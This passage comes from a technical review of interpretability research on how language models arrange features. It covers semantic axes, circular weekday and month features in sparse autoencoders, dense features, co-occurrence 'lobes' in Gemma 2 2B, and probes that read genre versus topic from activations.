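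Kozlowski and Boutyline then tested whether these overlaps affect what the model does. They asked it, for instance, whether it associated "piano" more with "soft" or "hard". While it processed the word "piano", they added a vector along the beautiful–ugly axis, a third as long as the activation. This changed the probability of "soft", even though they had intended to change only beauty. Across pairs of axes, the cosine between the two axes predicted the direction and size of these off-target effects.

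Kozlowski and colleagues found the same relationship when they moved the token embeddings. In the smallest Gemma model, off-target effects averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs. Off-target effects were much weaker in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but so were the intended effects. This suggests that the Llama model is harder to steer in general, so its weaker off-target effects don't necessarily mean that its axes are more independent.

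The off-target effects have two possible explanations. Later layers may read softness along the soft–hard axis, in which case a push along beautiful–ugly changes that reading in proportion to the cosine between the axes. Alternatively, the model may represent the piano as more beautiful and then infer in later layers that it is soft, because beautiful things are often soft. The second explanation doesn't require the axes to overlap, but it predicts the same correlation because the cosines follow human associations. Subtracting the soft–hard component from the beautiful–ugly axis and steering with the remainder could distinguish the two. The effect on "soft" should disappear under the first explanation and persist under the second.

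### Neighbourhoods and circles among SAE features

These studies took their scales from psychology. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find features without a predefined list, and their decoder vectors also cluster by meaning. A larger SAE often replaces one feature from a smaller SAE with several narrower ones that point in similar directions, which researchers call feature splitting.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* used these neighbourhoods to search for features that need more than one dimension. The search in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, went as follows:

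1. Group the decoder vectors by cosine.
2. For each group, rebuild the activations from the features in that group alone.
3. Plot the rebuilt activations along their principal components and look for a shape.

In both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the weekdays and the months each lay in order around a circle, as did the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. The circles usually appeared in the second and third components because the first measured how strongly the group was active, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

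Similar directions for the seven weekdays would show only that the model groups them together. Finding them in order around a circle would be more specific evidence, because there are 360 ways to place seven items around a circle, ignoring rotation and reflection. For 12 items there are about 20 million, so a search through thousands of groups might find the weekdays in order by luck, but not the months.

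The paper also tested whether a two-dimensional shape could be split into two simpler features. One test checks whether rotating the points can make their two coordinates statistically independent. The other looks for a line onto which many points project near zero, as they would if two features were never active together. The circles were among the hardest groups to split in either way.

Such shapes were rare in this search. The researchers plotted the 500 tightest of 1,000 groups from GPT-2 and about 2,000 groups from Mistral 7B. Most had no obvious structure, and in Mistral 7B only the weekday and month groups clearly had any. But the researchers chose the groups by cosine and judged them by eye from two-dimensional plots, so they could have missed shapes that are visible only in more dimensions or whose features have dissimilar decoder vectors.

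The search also can't show whether different groups are nearly orthogonal, as the paper's revised superposition hypothesis requires. One version of the grouping puts any two vectors with a cosine above a threshold into the same group, so vectors from different groups have small cosines by construction. But the groups' subspaces can still be close. For example, if vectors a and b in one group have a cosine of 0.9, a vector in another group can have a cosine of 0.2 with a and −0.2 with b, yet lie only 27° from the plane containing a and b.

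### What superposition leaves unexplained

The simplest account of superposition explains why feature directions overlap, but not why a particular feature points where it does. Suppose a researcher has an accurate description of every feature in a layer and a record of when each is active. The researcher then builds a copy of the layer's activations in which the same features are active on the same texts, but each feature has an arbitrary direction from a nearly orthogonal set. The copy would be less useful than the original, because the descriptions and the record don't contain everything that matters. The Monday feature would be no closer to the Tuesday feature than to a feature for tax law, and a later layer that counts days by moving around the circle of weekday features could no longer do so.

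The positions of features therefore contain information that their descriptions omit. Adding the decoder matrix to the descriptions would reproduce the positions without explaining them. Adding the cosine between every pair of features would have the same drawback, because these cosines determine the whole arrangement up to a rotation or reflection.

In the circles and the semantic axes, related features overlap in a consistent pattern. This also counts against a possible defense of superposition, that only a feature's total interference matters and not which features it comes from. Co-occurrence theories from Karkada and colleagues and from Prieto and colleagues now use the statistics of text to explain some of these patterns, including the circle of months. These theories supplement superposition by explaining why features are positioned where they are.

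More radically, the features themselves may be a by-product of some other organisation. For example, sentences with similar meanings might lie close together, so that sentences about blue boats are near sentences about other boats and near sentences about other blue things. An SAE could find a "boat" feature and a "blue" feature in such a space even if the model computed with distances between sentences and never used those two directions. Good reconstruction by an SAE does not rule out this possibility.

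### Features that are active much of the time

Superposition depends on most features being rare, but some SAE features are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested, mainly in Gemma 2 2B, whether these dense features come from the model or from SAE training. They removed the subspace spanned by the dense features from activations near the model's last layer, then trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned far fewer dense features than the original. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of rarer features did not have this effect. The result held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 entries. The dense features therefore appear to reflect something in the model's activations.

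Many dense features form pairs with nearly opposite decoder vectors. In the toy models of 2022, an opposite pair represented two different features that were seldom active together. A pair of dense features more likely represents a single quantity that can be positive or negative. Because an SAE's activations can't be negative, it needs a separate feature for each sign. A cosine near −1 between two decoder vectors can therefore result from the SAE's design, and doesn't necessarily mean that the model stores two different features in one dimension.

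Some dense features track a token's position in its sentence or paragraph. Others distinguish content words, such as nouns and verbs, from function words, affect how uncertain the model's prediction is, or make next tokens that begin with a certain letter more likely. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense features. They also warn that an SAE may find the right subspace but the wrong directions within it, because dense features are active together so often that many different combinations reconstruct the activations equally well. If so, the subspace is safer to study than the angles between the directions in it.

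They measured the median principal angle between the dense subspaces of every pair of layers. The layers fell into three groups. Layers 0 to 4 had similar subspaces, layers 10 to 22 shared a different one, and the last few layers differed from everything before them. For comparison, two random 50-dimensional subspaces of a 2,304-dimensional space, the width of Gemma 2 2B, would have a median angle of about 83°. Some similarity between neighbouring layers is expected, because each layer adds to the residual stream and leaves the rest in place. The changes after the early layers and near the output are more informative, and they match a shift from tracking position to preparing the next token.

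Some pairs of dense features in the middle layers appear to change their meaning from text to text. The two ends of one line corresponded to facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one passage, but to healthcare and a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model along such lines and asked another language model which end each continuation resembled. For the 11 pairs on which steering had worked best, the second model gave no clear answer in 2% to 5% of cases when its examples came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. Pairs selected this way may not be typical, and they may have a general meaning that is hard to identify. If this interpretation is right, a direction can mean different things in different texts even though its angles to other directions are fixed.

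Dense features also complicate comparisons between genres. Features for sentence position or word class will be active in both news reports and stories, so a subspace fitted to either genre is likely to include them.

### How the autoencoder affects the angles

An SAE's training settings can change the angles between its decoder vectors while the language model stays the same. Miller and colleagues reduced the overlaps between these vectors by adding a penalty for them. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports a change without such a penalty, in features that detect words beginning with "a" or with pairs of letters such as "ac". The median cosine among 22 such features was 0.144 (about 82°) in an SAE with 32,768 entries. It was 0.008 (about 89.5°) among the features chosen for the same prefixes in an SAE with 131,072 entries. The larger SAE also used 128 active features per token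 instead of 64, so the comparison doesn't show which setting was responsible.

Curved structures make the angles depend on the SAE in another way. Suppose a model places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle. An SAE could describe every point on the circle with two perpendicular pairs of opposite vectors. It could also use one vector for each day, in which case the vectors for neighbouring days would have a cosine of 0.62. Both descriptions are exact, so the decoder angles would show which description the SAE learned, not how the model arranged the days.

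Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied this choice for curves and surfaces in activation space, which they call manifolds. In "compact capture", the same few features describe the whole shape. In "shattering", each feature covers its own small part. "Dilution" falls between the two, with many features covering overlapping parts. They first trained SAEs on artificial mixtures of known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, and produced all three outcomes by changing how many features could be active at once.

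They then trained five kinds of SAE on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B and found dilution. Reconstructing a manifold took many more features than the manifold had dimensions. In the manifold for calendar years, some features responded to the final digit, so they became active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. Much of this work took place at the interpretability company Goodfire, whose plain-language account, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, gives the example of a temperature curve. A feature for cold weather is active at one end of the curve and a feature for extreme heat at the other.

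If several features describe one curve, the cosines between them may not show that they belong together. Bhalla and colleagues compared ways of grouping nine features, three each for colours, weekdays and temperature. Decoder cosines did not recover the three groups, but a measure of how often one feature is active when another is active did. An Ising model also recovered them. This statistical model estimates how strongly each pair of features tends to appear together or exclude each other, after accounting for how often each feature appears and for the pair's links through other features.

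In the search that found the circles of weekdays and months, by contrast, grouping features by cosine worked, while grouping them by how often they were active together produced nothing interesting. The two results are compatible because features that divide a circle among themselves are rarely active together. Counting joint activity therefore misses their connection, but an Ising model can detect it from their strong tendency to exclude one another. The comparison by Bhalla and colleagues also covers only nine features, too few to dismiss decoder cosines in general.

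*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) argues that decoder cosines are better than encoder cosines for detecting duplicate features, because the demand for sparsity can make encoder vectors similar even when the features don't share a meaning. This is a reasonable use of decoder cosines, since two decoder vectors with a cosine near 1 add almost the same thing to the reconstruction. A low cosine is weaker evidence that two features are unrelated, because features with nearly orthogonal decoder vectors can still describe parts of the same curve.

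### Angles among features that are active together

Very few studies have directly measured the angles between features that are active on the same text. The clearest measurement so far is an average cosine of about 0.29 in GPT-2. This is evidence against local near-orthogonality, although the way an SAE selects features may have inflated the figure.

SAE training can also lower the cosines. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) analyses SAEs that use the same unit vector to detect a feature and to reconstruct it. If two features are active together in such an SAE, any overlap between their vectors causes interference in both readings. Training therefore pushes these vectors towards right angles, but does not do this for pairs that are never active together. As a result, the SAE could show local near-orthogonality that the language model itself lacks. Most SAEs learn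 separate vectors for detection and reconstruction, which lets them correct for overlap, as in the "cat" and "happy" example. The pressure on their decoder vectors should therefore be weaker.

The semantic axes offer evidence that doesn't depend on an SAE. A word such as "piano" has a position on the beautiful–ugly axis and on the soft–hard axis at the same time, and the axes for related scales overlap. If each axis is a single feature, local near-orthogonality fails for these features. But each axis may combine several features. Suppose every axis consists of a shared good–bad direction g and a part cᵢ specific to that scale:

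axisᵢ = 0.5g + 0.87cᵢ

Even if g and all the cᵢ are orthogonal unit vectors, any two axes have a cosine of 0.25. The overlap would come from how the researcher built the axes, since the underlying features would be exactly orthogonal. Such a shared component would also fit the finding that good versus bad dominates the low-dimensional structure.

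## Document types among sparse autoencoder features

The decoder vectors of SAE features typical of code might lie in a different part of activation space from those of features typical of conversation. One can test this by grouping features by the texts on which they are active, ignoring their directions, and then checking whether the vectors in each group point in similar directions. Li, Michaud and colleagues did this for one SAE in *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024; published in *Entropy* in 2025) and called the groups "lobes", after the lobes of the brain.

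### Counting which features fire together

The procedure had five steps:

1. Run 50,000 documents from The Pile, a large public collection of text with labelled sources, through Gemma 2 2B. Use at most 1,024 tokens from each document.
2. At layer 12, about halfway through the model, record which features of a 16,000-feature SAE fire. On average about 41 features are active on each token, and a feature counts as firing if its activation exceeds 1.
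3. Cut the text into blocks of 256 tokens. Two features fire together if both fire somewhere in the same block, even on different tokens.
4. From these counts, compute a score for how strongly each pair of features is associated.
5. Treat the scores as the strengths of links in a network, and use spectral clustering to divide the network into a chosen number of groups, cutting as little link strength as possible relative to the size of the groups.

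The decoder vectors play no part in any of these steps. For step 4, Li and colleagues compared five scores and preferred the phi coefficient. Suppose that, out of N blocks, the first feature fires in a and the second in b. Both fire in m₁₁ blocks, neither in m₀₀, only the first in m₁₀ and only the second in m₀₁. Then

φ = (m₁₁m₀₀ − m₁₀m₀₁) / √(a(N − a)b(N − b)).

This is the ordinary correlation between two variables that each equal 0 or 1. The table gives all five scores for two pairs of features. In both pairs, one feature fires in 100 of 10,000 blocks and the other in 200. The associated pair fires together in 50 blocks and the unrelated pair in 2, the number expected by chance.

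| Score | Formula | Associated pair | Unrelated pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | m₁₁ / (m₁₁ + m₁₀ + m₀₁) | 0.20 | 0.007 |
| Dice | 2m₁₁ / (a + b) | 0.33 | 0.013 |
| Overlap | m₁₁ / (smaller of a and b) | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Simple matching | (m₁₁ + m₀₀) / N | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Phi | as above | 0.34 | 0 |

Simple matching hardly distinguishes the pairs, because it counts every block in which neither feature fires as agreement. Phi is the only one of the five measures that is zero for unrelated features however often they fire. For example, two unrelated features that each fire in half of all blocks would have a Jaccard score of 0.33.

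The number of lobes is an input to the method, so finding two or three is not a discovery about the model. Other clustering methods have settings that affect the result just as much. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) linked SAE features in a driving network whenever their phi exceeded a threshold. The main analysis used a threshold of 0.35, but at 0.20, 238 of the 258 features merged into a single cluster.

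### Code, conversation and science

With two lobes, about half the features were active on code and mathematics and the other half on English text. With three, the English half mostly split into a lobe for dialogue and short messages and a lobe for long scientific papers. All five scores produced a lobe for code and mathematics.

Li and colleagues based these descriptions on another analysis of 256-token blocks, this time from 10,000 documents in The Pile. They assigned each block to the lobe that had the largest share of its features firing, and counted the assignments for each document source. Blocks of code and mathematics went disproportionately to one lobe. Chat comments and parliamentary proceedings went more often to the second, and scientific papers to the third.

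These counts exaggerate how cleanly the lobes separate. If 5.1% of one lobe's features and 5.0% of another's fire in a block, the whole block counts towards the first. The clustering grouped features that fire on the same documents, so the counts describe the lobes but don't test them independently. Neither the clustering nor the counts use the geometry of the features.

The lobes are also hard to interpret as genres. The Pile's labels record where a document came from, and documents from one source tend to share a topic, a format and a vocabulary as well as a purpose. Chat logs differ from scientific papers in all of these. Code differs from English prose in its language, a much larger difference than that between a news report and a short story. Parliamentary proceedings and chat comments share a lobe, which is the most suggestive result for genre. Their subjects and levels of formality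 have little in common, but both consist of people responding to one another. With only three lobes, though, they may share one simply because neither resembles code or a scientific paper.

### Two tests of position

Li and colleagues used two tests to find out whether features in the same lobe have similar decoder vectors.

For the first, they clustered the features again, this time by the cosines between decoder vectors, and compared the result with the lobes using adjusted mutual information (AMI). Mutual information is how much knowing a feature's cluster in one grouping reduces uncertainty about its cluster in the other. The adjustment subtracts the agreement expected by chance, so AMI is about 0 for unrelated groupings and 1 for identical ones. As a null model, they randomly permuted the labels of the cosine clusters many times. The true AMI was 954 standard deviations above the average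 for permuted labels.

For the second test, they trained a linear classifier on 80% of the features to predict a feature's lobe from its decoder vector, and tested it on the rest. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each lobe, so that always guessing the larger lobe would score no better than chance. For this test, the null model replaced every decoder vector with a random unit vector. Balanced accuracy with the real vectors was 74 standard deviations higher than with the null model.

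*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that decoder vectors don't determine which features fire, so a link between firing and decoder position is not true by definition. The lobe study is therefore evidence of a real association, though this reasoning doesn't establish how large it is.

### How large the effect is

Li and colleagues show the raw values only in plots. The axis labels run from 0 to 0.06 for the AMI test and from 0.5 to 0.8 for the accuracy test. They don't state how many lobes they used for these two tests, but chance accuracy with two lobes is 0.5.

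The 954 standard deviations give a more exact estimate. If two unrelated groupings each split n features in half, the standard deviation of their AMI is about 1/n. For 16,384 features that is 0.00006, so 954 standard deviations correspond to an AMI of about 0.06, which matches the plot. Two half-and-half groupings with an AMI of 0.06 agree on about 64% of features, compared with 50% by chance.

The large number of standard deviations therefore comes mostly from the number of features. The same 64% agreement would be about 58 standard deviations with 1,000 features and about 6 with 100. Finer groupings agreed somewhat better, but the axis labels still go no higher than 0.2 for up to about a thousand clusters.

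The accuracy test gives a stronger result, perhaps close to 80%, because it is an easier test. The classifier is fitted using the lobe labels, so it can use whichever direction best separates the lobes, while clustering by cosine similarity has to recover the same division without the labels. Decoder vectors contain a good deal of information about document type, but they are not arranged mainly by it.

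### What the null models leave open

Permuted labels and random vectors both remove every connection between a feature's direction and when it fires. Any such connection, even one that has little to do with document type, will make the real data differ from these controls.

One possible explanation for the result is how often features fire. Two features can have a high phi only if they fire at similar frequencies. If one fires in 1% of blocks and another in 25%, their phi cannot exceed 0.17, even if the rarer feature fires only when the more common one does. Clustering by phi may therefore partly sort features by frequency. A feature's decoder position also depends on its frequency. In another SAE trained on the same layer, Li and colleagues found that features that fired at different frequencies aligned with principal components of different rank. Permuting the decoder vectors only among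 features of similar frequency would show how much of the result remains after controlling for frequency.

Feature splitting can also inflate the classifier's test accuracy. Suppose an SAE has eight narrow features for Python loops, all pointing in similar directions. They will probably fall in the same lobe, and a random 80–20 split will usually put some of them in the training set and some in the test set. The classifier can then place a test feature by its similarity to a training feature, without learning anything common to code in general. Shuffling tokens instead of documents causes the same problem. Keeping each family of similar vectors on one side of the split would avoid it.

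The SAE might also create the alignment. In tests on artificial data, *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) found that an SAE clearly recovered the true features only if their co-occurrence stayed below a threshold. Above it, a decoder vector could be a blend of features that occur together. If the model has orthogonal features for "quotation" and "date", and the SAE learns one vector for "quotation" and another for both together, the two vectors have a cosine of 0.71.

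### Lobes and subspaces

Lobes that can be told apart by position can still span the same subspace. Each of the two lobes contains about 8,000 decoder vectors in a 2,304-dimensional space, so each almost certainly spans the whole space, which would make every principal angle between the two spans 0°.

The separation could also be very slight. Suppose the decoder vectors are random except that those in the code lobe have an average component of 0.02 along one direction and those in the English lobe have −0.02. A cut at zero along that direction classifies about 83% of features correctly, because the random spread of the components is only 0.021. Yet two vectors in the same lobe have an average cosine of only 0.0004. This resembles case B from the start, where only an offset distinguishes the genre. If activations on code share a fixed offset and each code feature includes a small part of it,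 lobes will appear even without code-specific dimensions of variation.

Li and colleagues also present two-dimensional t-SNE maps in which the lobes look like separate regions. Like UMAP, t-SNE doesn't preserve angles, so the maps can't show how far apart the lobes are in the full space.

Clusters much tighter than the lobes also span several dimensions. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) grouped decoder vectors by similarity; in Mistral 7B, it linked vectors with a cosine of at least 0.5. It then counted the principal components needed to explain 80% of each cluster's variance. The median cluster had 1.67 vectors per component in Mistral 7B and 2.18 in GPT-2. The paper takes these ratios as a sign of shared low-dimensional structure, but orthogonal vectors would give a ratio of about 1.25 to 1.5, only a little below the Mistral figure.

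The lobe study did not compare how activations vary on different kinds of text, so it did not test for genre subspaces.

### Aligned or orthogonal?

The lobes support the prediction that features often active together have aligned directions, rather than the rival prediction that their directions are nearly orthogonal. A more direct measurement in the same study also supports alignment. For every feature, Li and colleagues found the features with the most similar decoder vectors and computed phi for each pair. Phi tended to be higher for closer neighbours, and it was lower for pairs chosen at random. The pattern was weaker at layer 0, where many features stand for single words.

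The lobe study's result also fits that of Prieto and colleagues, whose autoencoder placed words according to which others appeared in the same 20 records of Wikipedia. But both studies count joint activity over a stretch of text, while interference happens on a single token. The SAE features for Monday and Tuesday may both fire in a block about a week's schedule, but rarely on the same token. They would have similar decoder vectors and a high phi, yet would hardly ever interfere. Their overlap is consistent even with the co-occurrence argument. So the lobe study is evidence against near-orthogonality among features active on the same document, but it doesn't settle the question for features active on the same token. Recomputing phi token by token for the same pairs would separate the two cases.

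Li and colleagues do not claim to know why the structure forms. Either constructive interference or an offset shared by all activations on code would produce it.

### Other models and dictionaries

The lobe result comes from one SAE at one layer of a small model from 2024, and no published study seems to have repeated the full test on another language model. The nearest equivalent is *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), which studied an SAE trained on DINOv2, a vision model from Meta. Across pairs of features, the correlation between joint activity and the similarity of decoder vectors was 0.28, so joint activity accounted for only 8% of the variation in similarity. As with the lobes, the relationship was statistically significant but weak. On a two-dimensional map of the dictionary, the features most often active together were generally not neighbours.

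*A Universal Vibe?* (2026) studied a narrower topic, closer to genre: SAE features that respond to informal text in more than one language. It compared the average cosine among these features' decoder vectors with their similarity to 1,000 random features, and described the informal features as clustered. Cosines among the random features averaged 0.0007 at one layer and 0.0014 at another, so a component shared by the whole dictionary can't explain the clustering. An average cosine is also easier to interpret than a number of standard deviations, because it doesn't grow with the number of features.

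Researchers have continued to group features that activate together without examining their directions. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) linked the 1% of feature pairs with the highest normalised mutual information and obtained 814 clusters of at least four features. Clusters this fine would allow a better test than two or three lobes, because some might separate genres within English prose.

The type of SAE may also matter. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) argues that standard SAEs favour uncorrelated vectors because they select all the features for an activation at once. An SAE that subtracts one feature at a time can keep closely aligned vectors for features that are not active on the same input. If the lobes were much weaker in an SAE of this kind trained on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, much of the association would come from the SAE rather than the language model.

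## Reading genre from activations with probes

Li and colleagues grouped features without using genre labels and then looked at which documents each group matched. Training a genre probe, by contrast, requires labels. If the probe correctly predicts the genre of new texts, the activations contain information about genre itself or about a topic, vocabulary or layout that usually accompanies it.

### A genre probe in Mistral 7B

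Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, trained genre probes on Mistral 7B with two collections of text. They made the first one as follows:

1. They wrote 68 prompts meant to produce varied kinds of text, and used a Mistral model to expand the list to 669.
2. The instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B answered each prompt in at most 500 tokens.
3. GPT-4 Turbo divided the answers into chunks, mostly paragraphs, and labelled each one as instructional, explanatory, speech, narrative, code or other.
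4. People reviewed the labels and removed mislabelled chunks.

The paper reports 3,914 chunks, but its counts for the five named categories add up to 3,238. The second collection was the Corpus of Online Registers of English (CORE), which was already labeled. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues merged its categories into eight, ranging in size from 6,992 news reports to 214 instructional texts.

They ran each text through Mistral 7B and averaged the activations at each layer over the text's tokens. They then trained several standard classifiers on 80% of the texts and tested them on the rest. They measured performance with macro F1, which is the average of the genres' F1 scores, so the 214 instructional texts count as much as the 6,992 news reports. A genre's F1 score combines precision (how many of the texts assigned to the genre belong there) with recall (how many of the genre's texts the classifier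 finds). A classifier that always guessed "news report" would score 0.06 on CORE.

The best probes scored 0.98 on the synthetic texts and 0.71 on CORE. Scores rose with depth and were higher than those from a copy of the model with random weights.

Several features of the synthetic set make the 0.98 score less impressive. Code is easy to recognise from its brackets, and the human review probably removed some of the hardest cases. Each answer supplied about six chunks on average, and the paper mentions no rule to keep them on the same side of the train-test split. A probe could therefore have trained on one paragraph of a story and classified the next correctly because both mentioned the same characters. Both scores are also the best of many combinations of classifier and layer, and some of the classifiers may not have been linear.

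The synthetic categories aren't quite genres either, because they describe the function of a paragraph, while genre belongs to the whole text. In a story about an inventor, GPT-4 labelled one paragraph "explanatory", apparently because it describes his machine, and labelled the paragraphs around it "narrative".

### What random weights rule out

Probes could do better on the trained model than on the random one even if they rely on spurious correlations, because a trained model also represents the spurious cues better. The difference therefore doesn't show that the probes rely on true representations, although Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues argue that it does.

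A network with random weights still gives every token its own vector. Before the first layer, averaging these vectors over a chunk of text compresses 32,000 token counts into 4,096 numbers. Random vectors are nearly orthogonal, so a probe can recover some of the counts. *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift* (2023) cites an earlier experiment in which a linear probe on a random-weight network classified the sentiment of sentences with up to 80.7% accuracy. In *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), a search for readable features scored 0.679 in a random-weight Mistral 7B and 0.844 in the trained model, where 0.5 is chance. The paper attributes the random model's score to similarities between token vectors that survive the random layers.

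The control therefore shows that the architecture, the classifier and a scrambled list of words are not enough to reach the trained model's score, but the probe could still be detecting topic instead of genre. Suppose the news reports in a collection are mostly about trials. A trained model gives "defendant" and "accused" similar vectors, so a probe that has learned to associate "defendant" with news will also classify a report that uses "accused" as news. The random model gives the two words unrelated vectors, so the trained model would score higher even if it had no representation of genre.

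The paper calls its random model a control task, but the term usually means a task with arbitrary labels that a probe can learn only by memorising. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) attributes this definition to Hewitt and Liang. The probe's selectivity is its score on the real task minus its score on the control task. For the synthetic texts, one could give each of the 669 answers a random category, label all its chunks with that category, and test the probe on held-out chunks. A score above chance would show that the probe recognises individual answers.

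*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers a more sensitive measure than accuracy, based on how compactly a probe can encode the labels. This measure differs greatly between trained and randomly initialized models, but it can't separate genre from topic either.

### Topic is also easy to read

Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, studied texts of one genre on different topics. They used abstracts of scientific papers from computer science, electrical engineering, mathematics, physics, biology and statistics. At every layer of 11 open models, they took the activation at each abstract's last token and tested whether a flat boundary could separate two fields without error.

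In the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, all 15 pairs of fields were separable. In Mistral 7B, every pair was separable except computer science and electrical engineering. Separability increased towards the last layers, as did genre scores in the study by Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues, so the increase in their scores doesn't show that their probes were detecting genre.

Perfect separation can be trivial when there are few texts, because a flat boundary in d dimensions can separate up to d + 1 points in general position, whatever their labels. Saglam and colleagues left out two fields for this reason. Each remaining pair had more than 30,000 abstracts, and random labels for that many points in 4,096 dimensions would almost never be separable. But Saglam and colleagues describe no test on held-out abstracts. Wider models also have an advantage because they have more dimensions in which to place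 the boundary. The synthetic genre set has fewer chunks than Mistral 7B has dimensions, so a linear classifier could fit any labels on the training chunks, and only the held-out score is informative.

They also masked rare words, which are more likely to be technical terms. Computer science and electrical engineering stopped being separable at a masking threshold of 10%, but other pairs stayed highly separable up to 50–60%. Deleting the obvious topic words from a collection would therefore not stop a genre probe from using topic.

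The paper describes the topic subspaces near the output as nearly orthogonal, but the separability test doesn't measure angles.

### Genre classifiers on unfamiliar topics

In CORE, "sports report" and "news report" are separate classes that differ mainly in topic. A researcher can measure how much a classifier relies on topic more generally by testing it on topics missing from its training data.

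Roussinov and Sharoff (2023), in *BERT Goes Off-Topic*, tested how well genre classification transfers between topics, using six genres and 25 topics. They trained RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model, on the documents least related to a topic and tested it on those most related. With 1,000 training documents per genre, the average F1 was 78.8%, compared with 94.9% when the training documents covered the test topic. With 30 per genre, the average was 52.1%, compared with 77.0%.

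Even the lower scores are well above chance for six genres, so something other than topic carried over. It may have been the source of the texts, because all the reviews came from Amazon and all the instructions from Stack Exchange. Roussinov and Sharoff removed numbers and punctuation to reduce this problem, but wording also differs between sites.

Larger models showed the same weakness when they classified texts using a few examples in the prompt. In *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection*, Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina (2024) asked GPT-4o to choose between two genres. It was right 90.4% of the time with examples on the same topic as the test text and 68.8% with examples on other topics. Telling the model to use style, structure and purpose and ignore topic raised its accuracy with examples on other topics to 76.0%.

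Translations of the Bible allow tighter control, because they express the same content in different styles. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, trained RoBERTa-large to recognise which translation a passage came from. They varied the overlap in content between the translations:

α = 1 − I(C; S) / H(S)

Here H(S) is the uncertainty about which translation a passage comes from, and I(C; S) is how much knowing the passage's content reduces it. At α = 0, each translation supplies different passages, so content alone identifies the translation. At α = 1, every translation supplies the same passages, so content doesn't help identify it.

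| Overlap in training | Accuracy when content predicts the translation | Accuracy when it does not |
|---|---|---|
| None (α = 0) | 94.9% | 55.3% |
| Complete (α = 1) | 87.4% | 86.7% |

These results are for two translations, so chance is 50%. The classifier trained without overlap scored highest in the usual kind of test but had learned hardly any style. The 86.7% result shows that there was enough style to learn. This experiment changed all of the model's weights. Training a probe doesn't change them, but a probe can rely on content in the same way. The translations also differ in style, not genre.

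### Held-out sources and text baselines

A probe can depend on the sources of its training texts as much as on their topics. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) describes probes that predict a language learner's proficiency from an essay. They worked on essays from the collections used in training but failed on other collections. After about layer 25 of Qwen3-4B, the linear probe still worked on familiar collections but showed no transfer to new ones. A genre probe that improves with depth could have the same problem, so it needs to be tested on news from newspapers and stories from magazines that were not in its training data.

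The genre study of Mistral 7B also lacks a bag-of-words baseline, a classifier that uses only how often each word occurs. If word counts alone reached 0.98, the probe would give little evidence that the model does more than keep track of words. A stricter baseline would also include layout and punctuation. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) found that word length, capitalisation, punctuation density and the frequency of function words are linearly readable in a pretrained model. Some surface cues are part of genre, since manuals use more commands than novels do. If such a baseline matched the probe, the model could still represent genre, but the probe would give no evidence of a representation more abstract than these cues.

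Probes can beat classifiers based on single words, word sequences or sentence embeddings. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probed Llama 3.1 8B for three properties of the capabilities a user's request requires. On 220 requests with misleading surface cues, the probes got all three properties right 60% of the time, compared with 36% to 39% for the classifiers.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) uses the design that would transfer most easily to genre. It trained a probe on 13 topics to predict how much a model prefers one task to another, then tested it on a 14th, holding out each topic in turn. The probe outperformed one trained on a separate text-embedding model, and its lead was larger on topics left out of training.

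### Recent work on style and register

No published study seems to have combined matched topics, held-out sources and a text baseline when probing a language model for genre. Recent work on style and register uses some of these controls.

*Sampling Reveals Style* (2026) looked for style in sets of 30 variations generated from a single prompt, which keeps the topic roughly constant. The top principal components of the activations included formality and sarcasm, while those of a separate text-embedding model mostly reflected length and shared vocabulary. This suggests that the activations contain more information about style than is obvious from the surface of the text, although another language model named the components. Principal components are always orthogonal, so the paper's description of the style axes as orthogonal is not evidence of how the model arranges styles.

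*A Universal Vibe?* controlled for vocabulary by looking for informal-language features shared by English, Hebrew and Russian, which have different alphabets and few tokens in common. Its formal and informal texts could still differ in topic.

Separating style from content by training was less successful. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to create pairs of news headlines with the same content in different styles, and pairs with the same style but different content. The learned "style" mostly captured a headline's grammatical structure, because the prompt for preserving style had mainly preserved grammar. A genre probe trained on artificially rewritten texts could likewise learn artifacts of the rewriting prompt.

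### How well people agree on the labels

A probe can't be more reliable than the labels used to test it. *Can Humans Identify Domains?* measured agreement among annotators with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| | Single sentences | Five-sentence passages |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on 11 genres (kappa) | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Agreement on 10 topics (kappa) | 0.52 | 0.52 |
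| Agreement on 100 topics (kappa) | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Majority vote matches the source's genre | 68% | 81% |

All three annotators labelled "Is that all that's left?" as conversation, but it came from a work of fiction. Nothing in the sentence shows that it is fiction, so a probe that labelled it correctly would probably be using an accidental cue.

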